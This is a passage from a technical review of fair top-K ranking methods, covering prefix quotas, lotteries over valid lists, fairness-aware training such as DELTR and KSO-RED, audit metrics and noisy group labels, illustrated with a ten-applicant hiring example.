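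For the pool of ten, the result is A A B B A B B A A B. The largest fall is still from third to fifth, within the guaranteed factor of 2. The proof assumes groups that don't overlap, whole-number limits and some room between the minimums and maximums. It guarantees the group limits only as far down the list as each group has enough candidates, which here is the first block.

The guarantee is weaker when the limits apply to every run of consecutive positions, not just to fixed blocks. If two groups must each hold 40% to 60% of every 100 consecutive positions, the theorem guarantees only that each group gets 32 to 73 of them and that nobody is placed at more than 1.96 times their true position. For runs of ten, it guarantees no minimum, so the version for blocks is better for an employer with a short list.

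According to the paper, methods that set limits on prefixes had no comparable guarantee. These methods mostly aim for high total utility, which is possible even when one person falls far. In one of the paper's examples, a ranking that gives one group a 25% share has a higher NDCG than one with equal shares, but its largest individual fall is worse.

The paper tested the algorithm on the COMPAS and German credit data. It gave protected groups a larger share than FA\*IR and about the same share as the exact method of Celis and colleagues, with smaller falls in rank than the exact method. The comparison with the exact method is not quite fair, because the test required that method to meet the target share, rounded up, in every prefix. Even a target of 15% reserves first place for a protected candidate under this rule, so anyone else who deserved it falls to at least second, making γ at least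 2. Part of the difference in falls therefore comes from the stricter rule, not the algorithm.

These guarantees all depend on the true ranking being right, as the paper acknowledges. If the scores understate group B's merit, a fall like the one from third place to fifth may only correct that error.

### Sharing the loss through a lottery

A single list that meets group limits has to disappoint particular people. García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021), in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, use a lottery over valid lists to share the disappointment. They measure what person u gains or loses in ranking r by

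$$V(r,u) = f(\text{position of } u \text{ in } r) - g(u)$$

where f is the value of a position and g is what u deserves given their score. In the simplest version, V is the number of places a person rises, or minus the number they fall, compared with the order by score. A lottery is maxmin-fair if nobody's expected V can rise without lowering that of someone who is no better off.

In one example, four men and four women apply. Ranked by score, the men are in positions 1, 2, 4 and 5. Each gender must fill at least half of every prefix of three or more positions, rounded down. In the best single list that meets this rule, the men are in positions 1, 2, 5 and 7, so the last man falls two places while the first two keep their positions.

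The men's original positions add up to 12, and the best positions the rule allows them add up to 15. Together they must therefore fall at least three places. A lottery over four valid lists can share this equally, with an expected fall of 0.75 places for each man. (As printed, the most likely of the four lists has its last two people in the wrong order, which would give one man an expected fall of 1.25.)

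García-Soriano and Bonchi also prove that when the limits are all maximums on separate groups, the greedy method of Celis and colleagues produces the best single list for the person who loses most. This holds for any V of the form above, including the ratio between a person's old and new positions, so the greedy list has the lowest underranking of any valid list, even with limits on prefixes. The theorem does not give the size of that underranking, so it only partly fills the gap identified in the earlier paper.

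A program can find the lottery without going through every valid list. It gives each person a weight, finds the valid list with the highest weighted total of V, and then increases the weights of people who are still badly off. When the limits are all maximums, the greedy method can find the best list for given weights by sorting people by weight instead of by score, because a position has the same value f for everyone. The exact algorithm uses this step in a series of linear programs and finishes in polynomial time, with a manageable number of lists.

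Every list in the lottery meets the group limits. Within a group, someone with a higher score never has a worse expected position value, although a single list can reverse the order. In one of the four lists above, the man who was fifth by score comes first. With two groups, or when the limits are only maximums, the lottery has the smallest possible gap in expected V between the best-off and the worst-off person.

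García-Soriano and Bonchi tested the method on the 1,000 highest-scoring men and 1,000 highest-scoring women in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They required women to make up about 30% of every prefix. In the best single list, the person who lost most fell 358 places. Under the lottery, the largest expected fall was 186 places, and position-weighted utility was 0.9% lower. On law school data with a milder imbalance, the largest fall went from 10 places to an expected 5.5, with almost no loss of utility.

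These are averages over draws. Every valid list has a worst fall of at least 358, so someone still falls at least that far in every draw, and the lottery only keeps anyone from knowing beforehand who it will be.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of V. García-Soriano and Bonchi leave this choice open, but suggest a version for selection in which a person loses 1 if the group limits push them out of the top K and gains 1 if the limits bring them in. In the pool of ten, with two places for each group, three As compete for two places. The maxmin-fair lottery excludes each of them a third of the time, whether they scored .95 or .85. It always includes the B with .80, and gives each of the other four Bs a 25% chance of the last place, even the one with .40. The expected sum of scores is 3.20, compared with 3.40 for the best valid list. An employer who thinks that .95 is clearly better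 than .85 would need a V that depends more closely on the scores.

### Drawing lists without comparing scores between groups

Gorantla and colleagues use a lottery for a different reason. They assume that scores are reliable within each group but that comparisons between groups may be biased. Their lottery keeps the order within each group, gives every permitted division of the K places between groups the same probability, and, once it has chosen a division, favors no group at any position. They prove that exactly one lottery over valid lists satisfies these three rules.

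In the pool of ten, each group must get exactly two places, so the lottery can vary only the order of the groups. It chooses with equal probability among A A B B, A B A B, A B B A, B A A B, B A B A and B B A A. Each group therefore has a 50% chance of every position, which no single list can offer. But the same four people appear in every list, so the A applicant with .85 never gets an interview.

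Looser limits help. If each group may have one to three places, the lottery gives group A one, two or three places with equal probability. The applicant with .95 is then always on the list, the one with .90 two thirds of the time, and the one with .85 one third of the time. These chances depend only on the order within the group, so they would be the same if the third applicant had scored .60 instead of .85.

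If a group must have between L and U of the K places, its chance of filling each position is between L/K and U/K. An algorithm can draw from this lottery with exactly the right probabilities by counting the permitted ways to divide the places among the groups. It builds a table of how many ways the first few groups can fill a given number of places, then chooses each group's number of places with probability proportional to the number of ways to complete the list. This takes about K² steps per group. For long lists, a faster method based on random walks comes close to the right probabilities, provided the limits leave enough room. For limits on prefixes, the paper offers only a heuristic, with no proof that it draws lists with the right probabilities.

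In experiments on the German credit data and the Indian exam data, the lottery kept the protected group's chance of a place nearly constant over the top 100 positions. The algorithm that limits underranking achieved a higher NDCG but put most protected candidates towards the bottom. An employer should expect this difference, because that algorithm relies on comparisons of scores between groups and the lottery does not.

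### Odds for each person, limits for each list

An employer may want to set the odds for particular people. Suppose the scores in the pool of ten are too noisy to separate .90 from .85 in group A, or .75 from .65 in group B. The employer wants to give each of these four applicants a 50% chance of an interview and always include the best applicant from each group. Either of these lotteries does this:

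| Lottery | List drawn on heads | List drawn on tails | Places for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair to groups only on average | A (.95), A (.90), A (.85), B (.80) | A (.95), B (.80), B (.75), B (.65) | 1 or 3 |
| Fair to groups in every list | A (.95), A (.90), B (.80), B (.75) | A (.95), A (.85), B (.80), B (.65) | 2 |

Each applicant's chance of selection is the same in both lotteries, but only the lower one always selects two people from each group. Its expected sum of scores is 3.325, 2.2% below that of the best valid list. Giving the two lower-scoring applicants a chance causes this loss, if their scores are right.

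*Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* gives a general method for finding such lotteries. The employer sets group limits for each block of positions, and a minimum and maximum probability that each candidate appears in each block. These probabilities can come from φ-fairness, which ties a candidate's chance of a high place to their probability of being among the best.

Adding the group limits to the linear program used for exposure produces a table of probabilities that meets the limits on average, but sometimes no lottery over valid lists has those probabilities. Even finding the lottery that breaks the limits least often is NP-hard. The violations can be serious in a short list. When a lottery meets the limits only on average, the number of top-K places a group gets typically has a standard deviation of about √K, or roughly three places in a list of ten.

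The method avoids the problem by first recording only each candidate's probability of being in each block, ignoring the order within blocks. If the groups are separate or nested and this table of probabilities meets the group limits on average, it always splits into assignments that put each candidate in a single block and meet the limits exactly. The method then draws one of these assignments and sorts each block by score.

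Every list then meets the group limits, and each candidate's probabilities stay within the bounds the employer set. Only utility is approximate, because the simpler table loses information about positions within a block. For blocks of k positions and the usual weights, expected utility is at least

$$\frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_k}{k\,v_1}$$

times that of the best lottery that meets all the requirements. With logarithmic weights, this is 81% for blocks of two and 64% for blocks of four. For a list of ten treated as one block, it is only 45%. But if the employer interviews everyone on the list, all the weights are equal and the formula gives 100%, so the method loses nothing. The guarantee also improves when scores are close together. For the pool of ten, with one block of four, it rises from 64% to 75%.

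The paper tested the method on artificial data, image search results and a list of chess players divided into four groups. The method never broke a group limit or an individual requirement, and its utility was at most 6% below that of the other methods under the same requirements. The lottery from *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, with group limits that had to hold only on average, produced invalid lists when those limits were strict. The greedy method always met the group limits but fell far short of the individual requirements, because it produces a single list, which gives each person a chance of either 0 or 1.

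### The complaint of the person who loses the draw

If the coin lands on tails in the fairer lottery above, the applicant with a score of .90 loses an interview to the one with .85 only because of the coin flip. To the applicant who loses, this may seem more arbitrary than sorting by score.

García-Soriano and Bonchi reply that a procedure can be fair even if its outcome leaves someone with nothing. They consider lotteries useful even for one-time decisions, such as university admissions. They suggest publishing all the lists and their probabilities, so that candidates can check their own odds and verify that no other lottery would treat the worst-off person better. The employer can then hold the draw in public, so that outsiders can see that it really held a lottery.

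Sorting by noisy scores can be just as arbitrary, and it can exclude the same applicant repeatedly. Gorantla and colleagues describe several companies that use the same recruitment system and therefore see the same ranking. If ten employers use the list A A B B, the applicant with .85 misses all ten interviews. If each employer instead made a separate random draw that gave the applicant a 50% chance of an interview, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in a thousand.

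The reply is weaker for a single high-stakes decision. Gorantla and colleagues themselves warn that randomized rankings can be risky and opaque in such cases. Publishing the odds makes the lottery less opaque, but someone who loses still doesn't get another draw.

A lottery also fails when the evidence clearly separates the candidates. An applicant who scores .95 and loses a place to one who scores .85 has a good complaint if the scores are accurate to within .02, even if the employer held the draw openly. An employer can avoid this by guaranteeing places to the clearly stronger candidates and drawing lots only among those whom the scores cannot separate.

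## Training a ranking model to be fair in the top K

Most of the methods so far take scores as given and use each candidate's group to decide the order. An employer may not know applicants' groups, or may not be allowed to use them. If the fairness requirement is instead applied when training the model that produces the scores, the employer needs group labels only for the training data, as long as group membership is not a model input.

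Zhang and colleagues also argue that training gives a better trade-off than re-ranking, which adjusts the output of a model trained without regard to fairness. They write that a joint objective ensures that fairness cannot improve further without a loss of ranking quality. That would be true if training always found the best possible model, but this cannot be guaranteed for a neural network. Even the best model may do worse than re-ranking if group membership is not one of its inputs, because it must give the same score to two people who differ only in their group. If the scores are accurate, the linear program for exposure already finds the best trade-off. Training has a clearer advantage when scores are wrong within a group, because a retrained model can change the order within that group, whereas FA\*IR, for example, keeps each group in score order.

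In *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018) make a legal argument for addressing fairness during training. They read *Ricci v. DeStefano* as allowing an employer to consider racial impact while designing a test but not to reject the results afterwards, and they compare training a model to designing a test. The comparison is weaker if the model receives the applicant's group as an input. Their own model does, and because it is linear, the weight on group membership is a fixed number of points for belonging to a group. Title VII forbids such adjustments to employment test scores.

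### DELTR and the first place

Their method, DELTR, was one of the first to put fairness into the training of a ranking model. It extends ListNet, a standard training method that turns each candidate's score $h_i$ into a probability of taking first place:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

This formula is known as a softmax. ListNet trains the model to match the probabilities that the training rankings imply. DELTR treats $p_i$ as the candidate's exposure and adds a penalty when the protected group B has a lower average, $\bar p_B$, than group A:

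$$\text{loss} = L + \gamma\,\max(0,\; \bar p_A - \bar p_B)^2$$

Here L measures errors in the ranking and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero once group B reaches equality, so it never pushes the group further.

The experiments with DELTR show that leaving group membership out of a model's inputs does not always make its rankings fairer. In one, the researchers altered a set of expert rankings so that female experts always came below male experts. A standard model given the experts' gender put all the women at the bottom, and a model without that information did best. In another, engineering students from public high schools later earned better university grades than private-school students with the same test scores. Leaving out the type of school made the ranking less accurate and gave public-school students less exposure.

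DELTR did reasonably well in both cases, and it mostly lost less accuracy than FA\*IR for the same exposure. However, DELTR optimizes exposure, while FA\*IR works on group counts. The weight γ was also hard to choose. It ranged from 3,000 to 50 million across the experiments, and Zehlike and colleagues offer no systematic way to set it.

*Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto, 2024) points out a more basic limitation, which is that the penalty covers only the chance of coming first. The softmax also depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. In the pool of ten, it gives group B 46% of the exposure, but multiplying all the scores by ten reduces that share to 18% without changing the order. A model can therefore reduce the penalty by moving the scores closer together, without changing anyone's rank.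 The ranking loss L discourages this, but less effectively when γ is large.

### How KSO-RED finds the top K

Zhang and colleagues keep the softmax exposure but count only candidates in the top K. Their method, KSO-RED, aims for

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A,\; i \in \text{top } K} p_i \;=\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B,\; i \in \text{top } K} p_i$$

For each query (one search or one user), the penalty U is half the squared difference between the two sides. Unlike DELTR's penalty, U also applies when the minority group is ahead.

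Training adjusts a model in many small steps, using the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each change. This makes fairness in the top K hard to train for, because a small change in a score usually leaves the top K the same and only occasionally swaps one candidate for another. A loss that depends on who is in the top K is therefore flat in most places and jumps in others, so its gradient can't be used to decide which candidates to move across the cutoff.

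KSO-RED takes its solution from Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale Stochastic Optimization of NDCG Surrogates for Deep Learning with Provable Convergence*. An inner optimization finds the cutoff score λ that minimizes

$$(K+\varepsilon)\,\lambda + \sum_i \max(0,\; h_i-\lambda)$$

where ε is between 0 and 1. Raising λ by a small amount costs K + ε times that amount in the first term, and saves that amount once for every candidate who scores above λ. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as at least K + 1 candidates are above it, so the best λ is the (K+1)-th highest score. In the pool of ten, with K = 4, it is .75, and the four applicants above .75 are the top four.

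Two approximations make this smooth. The first rounds off the corner in the inner problem and adds a small quadratic term, so that λ changes gradually with the model. Qiu and colleagues prove that this moves the cutoff only slightly. The second replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a candidate is above the cutoff with a sigmoid:

$$\psi(h_i-\lambda) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h_i-\lambda)}}$$

This rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the cutoff. Training then minimizes F = L + C·U, averaged over queries, where C is the penalty weight. L is usually based on NDCG, with each candidate's rank replaced by a smooth count of the candidates who score higher.

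Computing all of this for millions of ratings at every step would take too long, so the algorithm samples a few users and films each time. These small samples give biased gradients because the penalty contains squares and ratios of sums. To reduce this bias, the algorithm keeps running averages of the sums and of the quantities needed to update λ. Training took 127 minutes, compared with 84 minutes for DELTR and over 25 hours for an adversarial method called Robust.

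### Tests on film ratings

Zhang and colleagues tested KSO-RED on 20 million ratings from MovieLens and 20 million from Netflix. They compared horror films with all others, documentaries with all others, and films from before 1990 with later ones. For each user, the model ranked 305 films, five of which the user had rated. The results below give the exposure gap in the top K, followed by NDCG. All the fairness methods use a penalty weight of 100,000.

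| Method | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | .0139 / .577 | .0069 / .591 | .0034 / .597 |
| KSO-RED | .0095 / .572 | .0042 / .585 | .0012 / .590 |
| SO-RED (penalty on the full list) | .0103 / .574 | .0063 / .589 | .0012 / .595 |
| NG-DE (NDCG loss with DELTR's penalty) | .0135 / .571 | .0048 / .586 | .0011 / .591 |
| DELTR | .0114 / .545 | .0042 / .566 | .0008 / .559 |

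At K = 50, KSO-RED had the smallest gap. It reduced the gap by about a third and NDCG by less than 1%. At K = 200, two methods that ignore the cutoff did at least as well on both measures, which is unsurprising because 200 films are two thirds of the list. Zhang and colleagues also varied C from zero to about a billion and concluded that KSO-RED consistently offers the best trade-off, but the results at K = 200 don't fit that conclusion well. The standard deviations of NDCG, about 0.05, are also larger than any difference between the methods.

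The gap in these results is calculated from softmax exposure, so it depends on the scale of the scores as well as on who is in the top K. In the pool of ten, the shortlist A A A B has a gap of .050 with the original scores and .140 if a model multiplies them by ten. Flatter scores could therefore account for part of a reduction in the gap. Measuring exposure by position, with weights that do not depend on the model, would avoid this problem.

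The task is also easier with films than in hiring, because the scoring model, NeuMF, learns a separate set of numbers for each film. It can learn to raise the scores of individual horror films without ever receiving the genre as an input. An employer's applicants are mostly people the model has never seen, so it would have to rely on their qualifications and background. The experiments compare KSO-RED only with other training methods, so they do not test the claim that training achieves a better trade-off than re-ranking.

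### Why convergence is not fairness

The theorem for KSO-RED guarantees only that training comes close to a stationary point of F. At such a point, the groups' exposure can still be unequal, even on the training data, because the gradients of the ranking loss and the penalty can cancel each other.

Making C very large does not guarantee a small exposure gap. If d is the exposure gap for a query, the penalty is d²/2 and its gradient is d times the gradient of d. This is zero when the gap is zero or when small changes to the model do not affect the gap. For example, if one member of group A scores far above everyone else, the softmax gives that person nearly all the exposure. Small changes in the scores then barely change the gap, so training can stall with the gap close to its maximum.

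With this smoothing, a model could also bring the penalty almost to zero while one group holds most of the shortlist. Suppose group A in the pool of ten keeps its scores of .95, .90, .85, .70 and .50, while group B scores .82, .81, .80, .79 and .78. The top four are still A A A B, with a real gap of .046. But the sigmoid gives every applicant a weight between .42 and .54, so the four applicants from B who miss the shortlist count almost as much as those who make it. The smoothed gap is only .0002, and it slightly favors group B.

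A steeper sigmoid would separate the top K more sharply, but it would make training harder because the gradient would be tiny for all candidates except those near the cutoff. Qiu and colleagues prove that their smoothed objective is, up to a constant factor, a lower bound on the real top-K NDCG. Their proof requires candidates outside the top K to have zero weight, but the sigmoid they suggest never gives exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues don't prove a similar bound for the exposure gap.

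The proof also does not quite cover the program they ran. That program ignores the gradient of the sigmoid, which measures how the penalty would change if a candidate moved across the cutoff. The remaining gradient can still raise group B's scores, because higher scores bring more exposure, but it is no longer the gradient of F. Qiu and colleagues also ignore the sigmoid's gradient and argue that it is close to zero after good initial training. But their argument concerns ranking quality, and the purpose of fairness training is often to move candidates across the cutoff.

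The theorem is also borrowed from that earlier paper, whose objective had no fairness term. The earlier version shows that the number of training steps can grow with the number of query-item pairs, which the shorter statement for KSO-RED omits. Both versions apply to a model picked at random from all the training steps, so they do not directly cover the final model, which a company would normally use.

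### From training data to new searches

A model with a small gap on its training data may still treat groups unequally in new searches. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank*, prove a limit on how much worse it can get. They treat ranking as a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether to return an item for a query. This lets them use fairness rules from classification, such as equal selection rates for both groups. For that rule, with probability at least 1 − δ,

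$$\text{gap on new data} \;\le\; \text{gap on training data} + 8\sqrt{\frac{2\left(v\ln\frac{2eNm}{v}+\ln\frac{24}{\delta}\right)}{N\,Q^2}}$$

The training data has N queries with m items each. Q is the smaller group's share of items, and v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of possible models is. The added term shrinks as N grows. The proof accounts for dependence between items returned for the same query.

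The bound is loose in practice. Suppose v is 10, each query has ten items, the smaller group makes up 30% of them, and δ is 5%. With a million training queries, the added term is still .48, although a gap in selection rates cannot exceed 1. Below about 200,000 queries, the added term is itself greater than 1, so the bound is uninformative. An employer can learn much more by testing the finished model on new data. By a standard inequality, 1,000 independent queries are enough to estimate the average gap per query to within about .04 with 95% confidence, if the gap is always between 0 and 1.

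The theorem also assumes that the model decides on each item independently, for example by returning everything that scores above a fixed threshold. So it does not cover a top-K list, in which each candidate's place depends on the others. The bound applies only to the average over queries, not to each one.

Konstantinov and Lampert nevertheless used top-K lists in their experiments. On 652 searches for scientific papers, with the papers grouped by author seniority, their training method reduced unfairness by up to 39% on average without a significant loss of ranking quality. DELTR achieved 26% and FA\*IR 41%, but FA\*IR's results varied much more with its settings. The comparison favors Konstantinov and Lampert's method because it uses the fairness measures that their method minimizes.

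### Building the requirement into the output

Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems*, object to penalties in general. An average over queries can hide large gaps in individual searches, especially if gaps in opposite directions cancel out. KSO-RED avoids this by squaring the gap for each query, but a low average can still include a few very unfair searches. They also consider it nearly impossible to choose a penalty weight that keeps the gap below a given limit, because the weight does not reliably determine the gap. The methods they criticize include the one in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (Singh and Joachims, 2019), which trains a randomized ranking directly.

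SPOFR puts the linear program for exposure inside the model. A neural network predicts each candidate's relevance, and the linear program finds the best lottery over rankings that keeps the exposure gap below the limit. Training adjusts the network to improve the utility of that lottery rather than the accuracy of the predictions. Because the program runs again for every new search, the limit holds in expectation for each one, however poor the predictions are. This guarantee comes from the linear program, so it would hold even without the special training.

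According to Dinh and colleagues, this takes a lot of computation, because the program must solve for n² probabilities for each list of n candidates at every training step, or about 93,000 for a list of 305 films. With more than two groups, meeting all the limits at once may also be impossible. Their own method replaces the fixed limits with an ordered weighted average, which sorts the groups by how well they do and can give the most weight to the worst-off. It is faster and always has a solution, but it does not force the gap below a chosen limit.

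Gorantla and colleagues adapt the Plackett-Luce model, a common way to produce randomized rankings, for an employer who needs a minimum number of candidates from each group in every list. The model draws a candidate for first place with probabilities given by a softmax of the scores, removes that candidate, and repeats for the next place. The ordinary version gives every possible list some chance of appearing, so it sometimes produces lists that miss the minimums. Redrawing until a valid list appears can take far too long when there are many groups.

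Their version first draws a pattern of groups that meets the limits, using their earlier lottery, which ignores scores. It then fills each group's positions with a separate Plackett-Luce draw among that group's members. In the pool of ten, with two places for each group, it might draw the pattern A B B A and then choose two applicants from each group. If every group has enough candidates, each list meets the limits by construction, both during training and in new searches. The model has to learn only the order within each group. They prove that each gradient estimate is fast to compute, but not that training finds the best model.

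They tested it on mortgage, credit and film data, including versions in which they multiplied the minority's relevance scores by a factor below 1. On these biased versions, their model ranked candidates by true relevance better than an unconstrained model did, and almost as well as a model trained on correct scores. This kind of bias suits the method because it leaves the order within each group unchanged. Their model also usually produced better rankings than an ordinary model whose lists they corrected after training. Training took 12 to 51 times as long as for the ordinary Plackett-Luce model, mostly because drawing the group patterns was slow.

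Zhang and colleagues classify both SPOFR and what appears to be the published version of this work as re-ranking, which helps explain why they consider training methods for top-K fairness lacking. The classification is partly reasonable, because both methods require every candidate's group label whenever they produce a list, so an employer who turned to training because group labels were unavailable can't use either method.

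## Checking whether a finished ranking is fair

An employer who buys ranking software usually gets lists without any proof of how the software treats groups, so someone has to check the lists. Choosing the groups and the fairness measure before seeing the results matters, because a person who chooses either one afterward can often find a combination that passes.

1. Record the groups, the value of K and the requirement, including the target and any position weights.
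2. Collect the lists. A single shortlist is enough to check a quota, but a claim about average exposure needs many lists from real searches.
3. Compute the measure for each list and keep the individual results as well as the average.
4. Estimate how much the result could vary by chance.
5. Compare the result with the best and worst values that any list from the same pool could have.

Chance can affect a group's average share even across many lists. Suppose group B gets an average of 40% of the places across 50 lists of ten, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between lists. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 33% to 47%. Treating the 500 places as separate draws would give 36% to 44%, which is too narrow because the places in one list all depend on the same search.

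In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the fairness results included no estimate of variability.

### One ranking, several verdicts

When an auditor compares two shortlists from the pool of ten, A A B B and B A A A, which one treats group B better depends on the measure.

| Measure for group B | A A B B | B A A A |
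|---|---|---|
| Share of places | 50% | 25% |
| Share of attention, logarithmic weights | 36% | 39% |
| Share of attention, halving with each place | 20% | 53% |
| Selection rate divided by group A's | 1.00 | .33 |

Measures also give conflicting results on real data. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, applied several published measures to the same systems and checked whether they ranked the systems in the same order from fairest to least fair. The search data came from 42 sets of rankings that research teams submitted to a contest on searching for scholarly papers, with papers grouped by the level of economic development associated with their authors. The recommendation data came from four algorithms that suggested books to 5,000 Goodreads users, with female authors as the protected group.

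There was no clear consensus among the measures, and pairs that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. The two that agreed most consistently were expected exposure loss and a measure of attention across groups. The first compares exposure with what relevance would justify, and the second measures how far each group's share of attention is from an equal split. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since two of the four comparisons involved only four or five systems.

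Raj and Ekstrand also had trouble calculating some measures. They dropped the family that includes rND, which compares group shares at positions 10, 20 and so on, partly because it counts any list with fewer than ten labeled candidates as perfectly fair, so a shortlist of four would always pass. Measures that divide one group's exposure by another's can become infinite when the second group has no places. For a single list, Raj and Ekstrand recommend comparing each group's share of attention with a chosen target, because this works with several groups, uncertain group membership and any position weights. They don't recommend a particular way to measure the distance from the target.

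*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) lists thirteen properties that a good measure should have and checks theoretically which of them eleven measures satisfy. Most satisfy only a few. For example, a measure should show which group is at a disadvantage, but rND does not. A measure's values should also stay within fixed bounds, but the ratio of two groups' exposures does not. Another measure, rRD, counts a top ten with only protected candidates the same as a top ten with none, because it avoids dividing by zero by setting the ratio of protected to other candidates to zero when a prefix contains no other candidates.

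The measures did much better for web search, where a system ranks a small selection from a huge collection, than for rankings of a whole population, such as everyone who applied for a job. An employer may want to compare such rankings from year to year, but this is difficult because a measure can change with the size of the pool. For example, if group A takes all four places in the pool of ten, the gap in average exposure per group member is .51. If the pool doubles to ten applicants from each group and A again takes all four places, the gap falls to .26, even though group B gets no places in either case.

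### The best score that was possible

A fairness score is hard to interpret without knowing what the fairest possible list would have scored. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) studied eight measures of whether a recommender gives individual items an equal chance to appear. For all eight, the best or worst value could be unreachable, which Rampisela calls non-realisability.

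One of them is Jain's index. If item i appears $c_i$ times across all users' lists and there are n items, the index is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}$$

The index is supposed to be 1 when the recommendations are perfectly fair, but that score can be impossible to reach. Suppose two users each see ten of 100 films. At most 20 films can appear, and showing 20 different films once each gives an index of only .20. If both users see the same ten films, the index is .10. A score of .20 therefore looks very unfair on a scale from 0 to 1, although it is the best possible in this case. Rampisela proposes corrected versions of some measures and explains why some other flaws cannot be fixed.

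Group measures can have the same problem in short lists. With logarithmic weights, the smallest possible difference in total exposure between the groups in the pool of ten is .30, for A B B A, and the largest is 2.56, for A A A A or B B B B. An auditor can rescale a result to this range:

$$\frac{\text{observed gap}-\text{smallest possible gap}}{\text{largest possible gap}-\text{smallest possible gap}}$$

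This gives .18 for A A B B and .62 for A A A B. The smallest possible gap is lower for a series of lists than for a single list, because alternating between A B B A and B A A B brings the average gap to zero. A website that always shows A B B A therefore has the smallest possible gap on each list but not over the series.

### When few candidates have group labels

Auditors often do not know which group each candidate belongs to, and finding out can be expensive or intrusive. Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, estimate a measure from a small labeled sample. They choose the sample at random but give candidates near the top a higher chance of selection, because those candidates matter most for exposure. To correct for this, they count each labeled candidate $1/\theta_i$ times, where $\theta_i$ is the candidate's chance of entering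 the sample. The estimate of group B's share of the top K is

$$\hat s_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{labeled members of B in the top } K}\frac{1}{\theta_i}$$

For example, an auditor might label all of the top five candidates in a list of 20 and give each of the other 15 a one-in-three chance of being labeled. Suppose one of the top five belongs to group B, as do two of the five labeled candidates further down. Those two each count three times, so the estimated share of group B is (1 + 6)/20, or 35%. The raw share among the ten labeled candidates is 30%.

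Kırnap and colleagues tested the method on 800 simulated search systems, with labels for 10% of the documents. The typical error in the protected group's exposure was .034, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was .042 when every document had the same chance of being selected for labeling, and .141 when the researchers removed the unlabeled documents and moved the others up. Favoring top-ranked documents in the selection made little difference for measures that count all positions equally.

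They describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning correct on average over many samples. This is true of a group's share or exposure, but not of an absolute or squared gap calculated from it. Even if a list is perfectly balanced, a sample will usually overstate or understate the group's share slightly, and both errors count as a positive gap. A small estimated gap may therefore come from sampling alone.

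The correction also works only if the auditor chooses the sample. If candidates decide whether to state their group, nobody knows the probabilities $\theta_i$, and those who decline may rank differently from those who answer.

### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels can cancel the effect of a quota without anyone noticing. Suppose an employer guesses groups from names, records the group A applicant who scored .90 as a member of group B, and then asks for the best list with two people from each group.

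| Position | Score | Recorded group | True group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .95 | A | A |
| 2 | .90 | B | A |
| 3 | .85 | A | A |
| 4 | .80 | B | B |

The list meets the quota exactly according to the recorded labels, but it is actually the sorted list, A A A B, so the quota has changed nothing. This kind of error is especially damaging because the mislabeled applicant has a high score, so an algorithm that selects the highest-scoring members of group B picks this person first.

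*Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) replaces the labels with probabilities. In its model, candidate i belongs to group g with a known probability $q_{ig}$, and errors for different candidates are independent. The probabilities might come from a classifier or from census data on names. They can also be known exactly if an organization changes some labels at random to protect privacy.

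An auditor can use the same idea to check a finished list. Suppose 40% of the people recorded as B are really in A, and 10% of those recorded as A are really in B. A four-person list with two recorded members of each group then contains an expected 2 × .6 + 2 × .1 = 1.4 true members of B, and has a 45% chance of containing at least two. That chance rises to 68% if three of the four are recorded as B, and to 82% if all four are.

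#### Adjusted limits

To produce a list, Mehrotra and Vishnoi limit the expected number of candidates from each group in every prefix. As in the method of Celis and colleagues, $U_{g,k}$ is the most that group g may have in the first k places, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if candidate i is in position j. Their program maximizes utility subject to

$$\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_{ig}\,x_{ij} \;\le\; U_{g,k}\left(1+\left(1-\frac{1}{2\sqrt{c}}\right)\gamma_k\right)$$

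$$\gamma_k = 12\,\ln\frac{2Kp}{\delta}\;\max_g\sqrt{\frac{1}{U_{g,k}}}$$

Here p is the number of groups, δ is the accepted probability of failure and c is a constant above 1. The slack $\gamma_k$ is necessary because a strict limit on the expected number can rule out every useful list, even when some good lists would probably come close to the original limit. The slack is smaller further down the list, where random errors in the labels tend to cancel out.

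The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true number from each group in every prefix is at most $1 + c\gamma_k$ times its limit. It also guarantees that the list has at least as much utility as any list that meets a somewhat stricter version of the first guarantee. Finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm solves a linear program that allows fractional values and then rounds the result, which weakens both guarantees slightly.

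The guarantee places no restriction on a typical shortlist. With ten places, two groups, a limit of five from each and a 10% chance of failure, $\gamma_{10}$ is about 32, so the theorem's upper bound for each group is more than 160 people. With equal limits for two groups, the bound rules nothing out until the list has over 60,000 places.

Some of this weakness is unavoidable. If every label is no better than a coin toss, the first two places go to the same group half of the time, whatever the algorithm does, and one group gets more than seven of the first ten places 11% of the time. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can improve on their guarantee by more than logarithmic factors. For a list of ten, however, those factors and the constant 12 determine whether the bound is useful.

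#### What the experiments found

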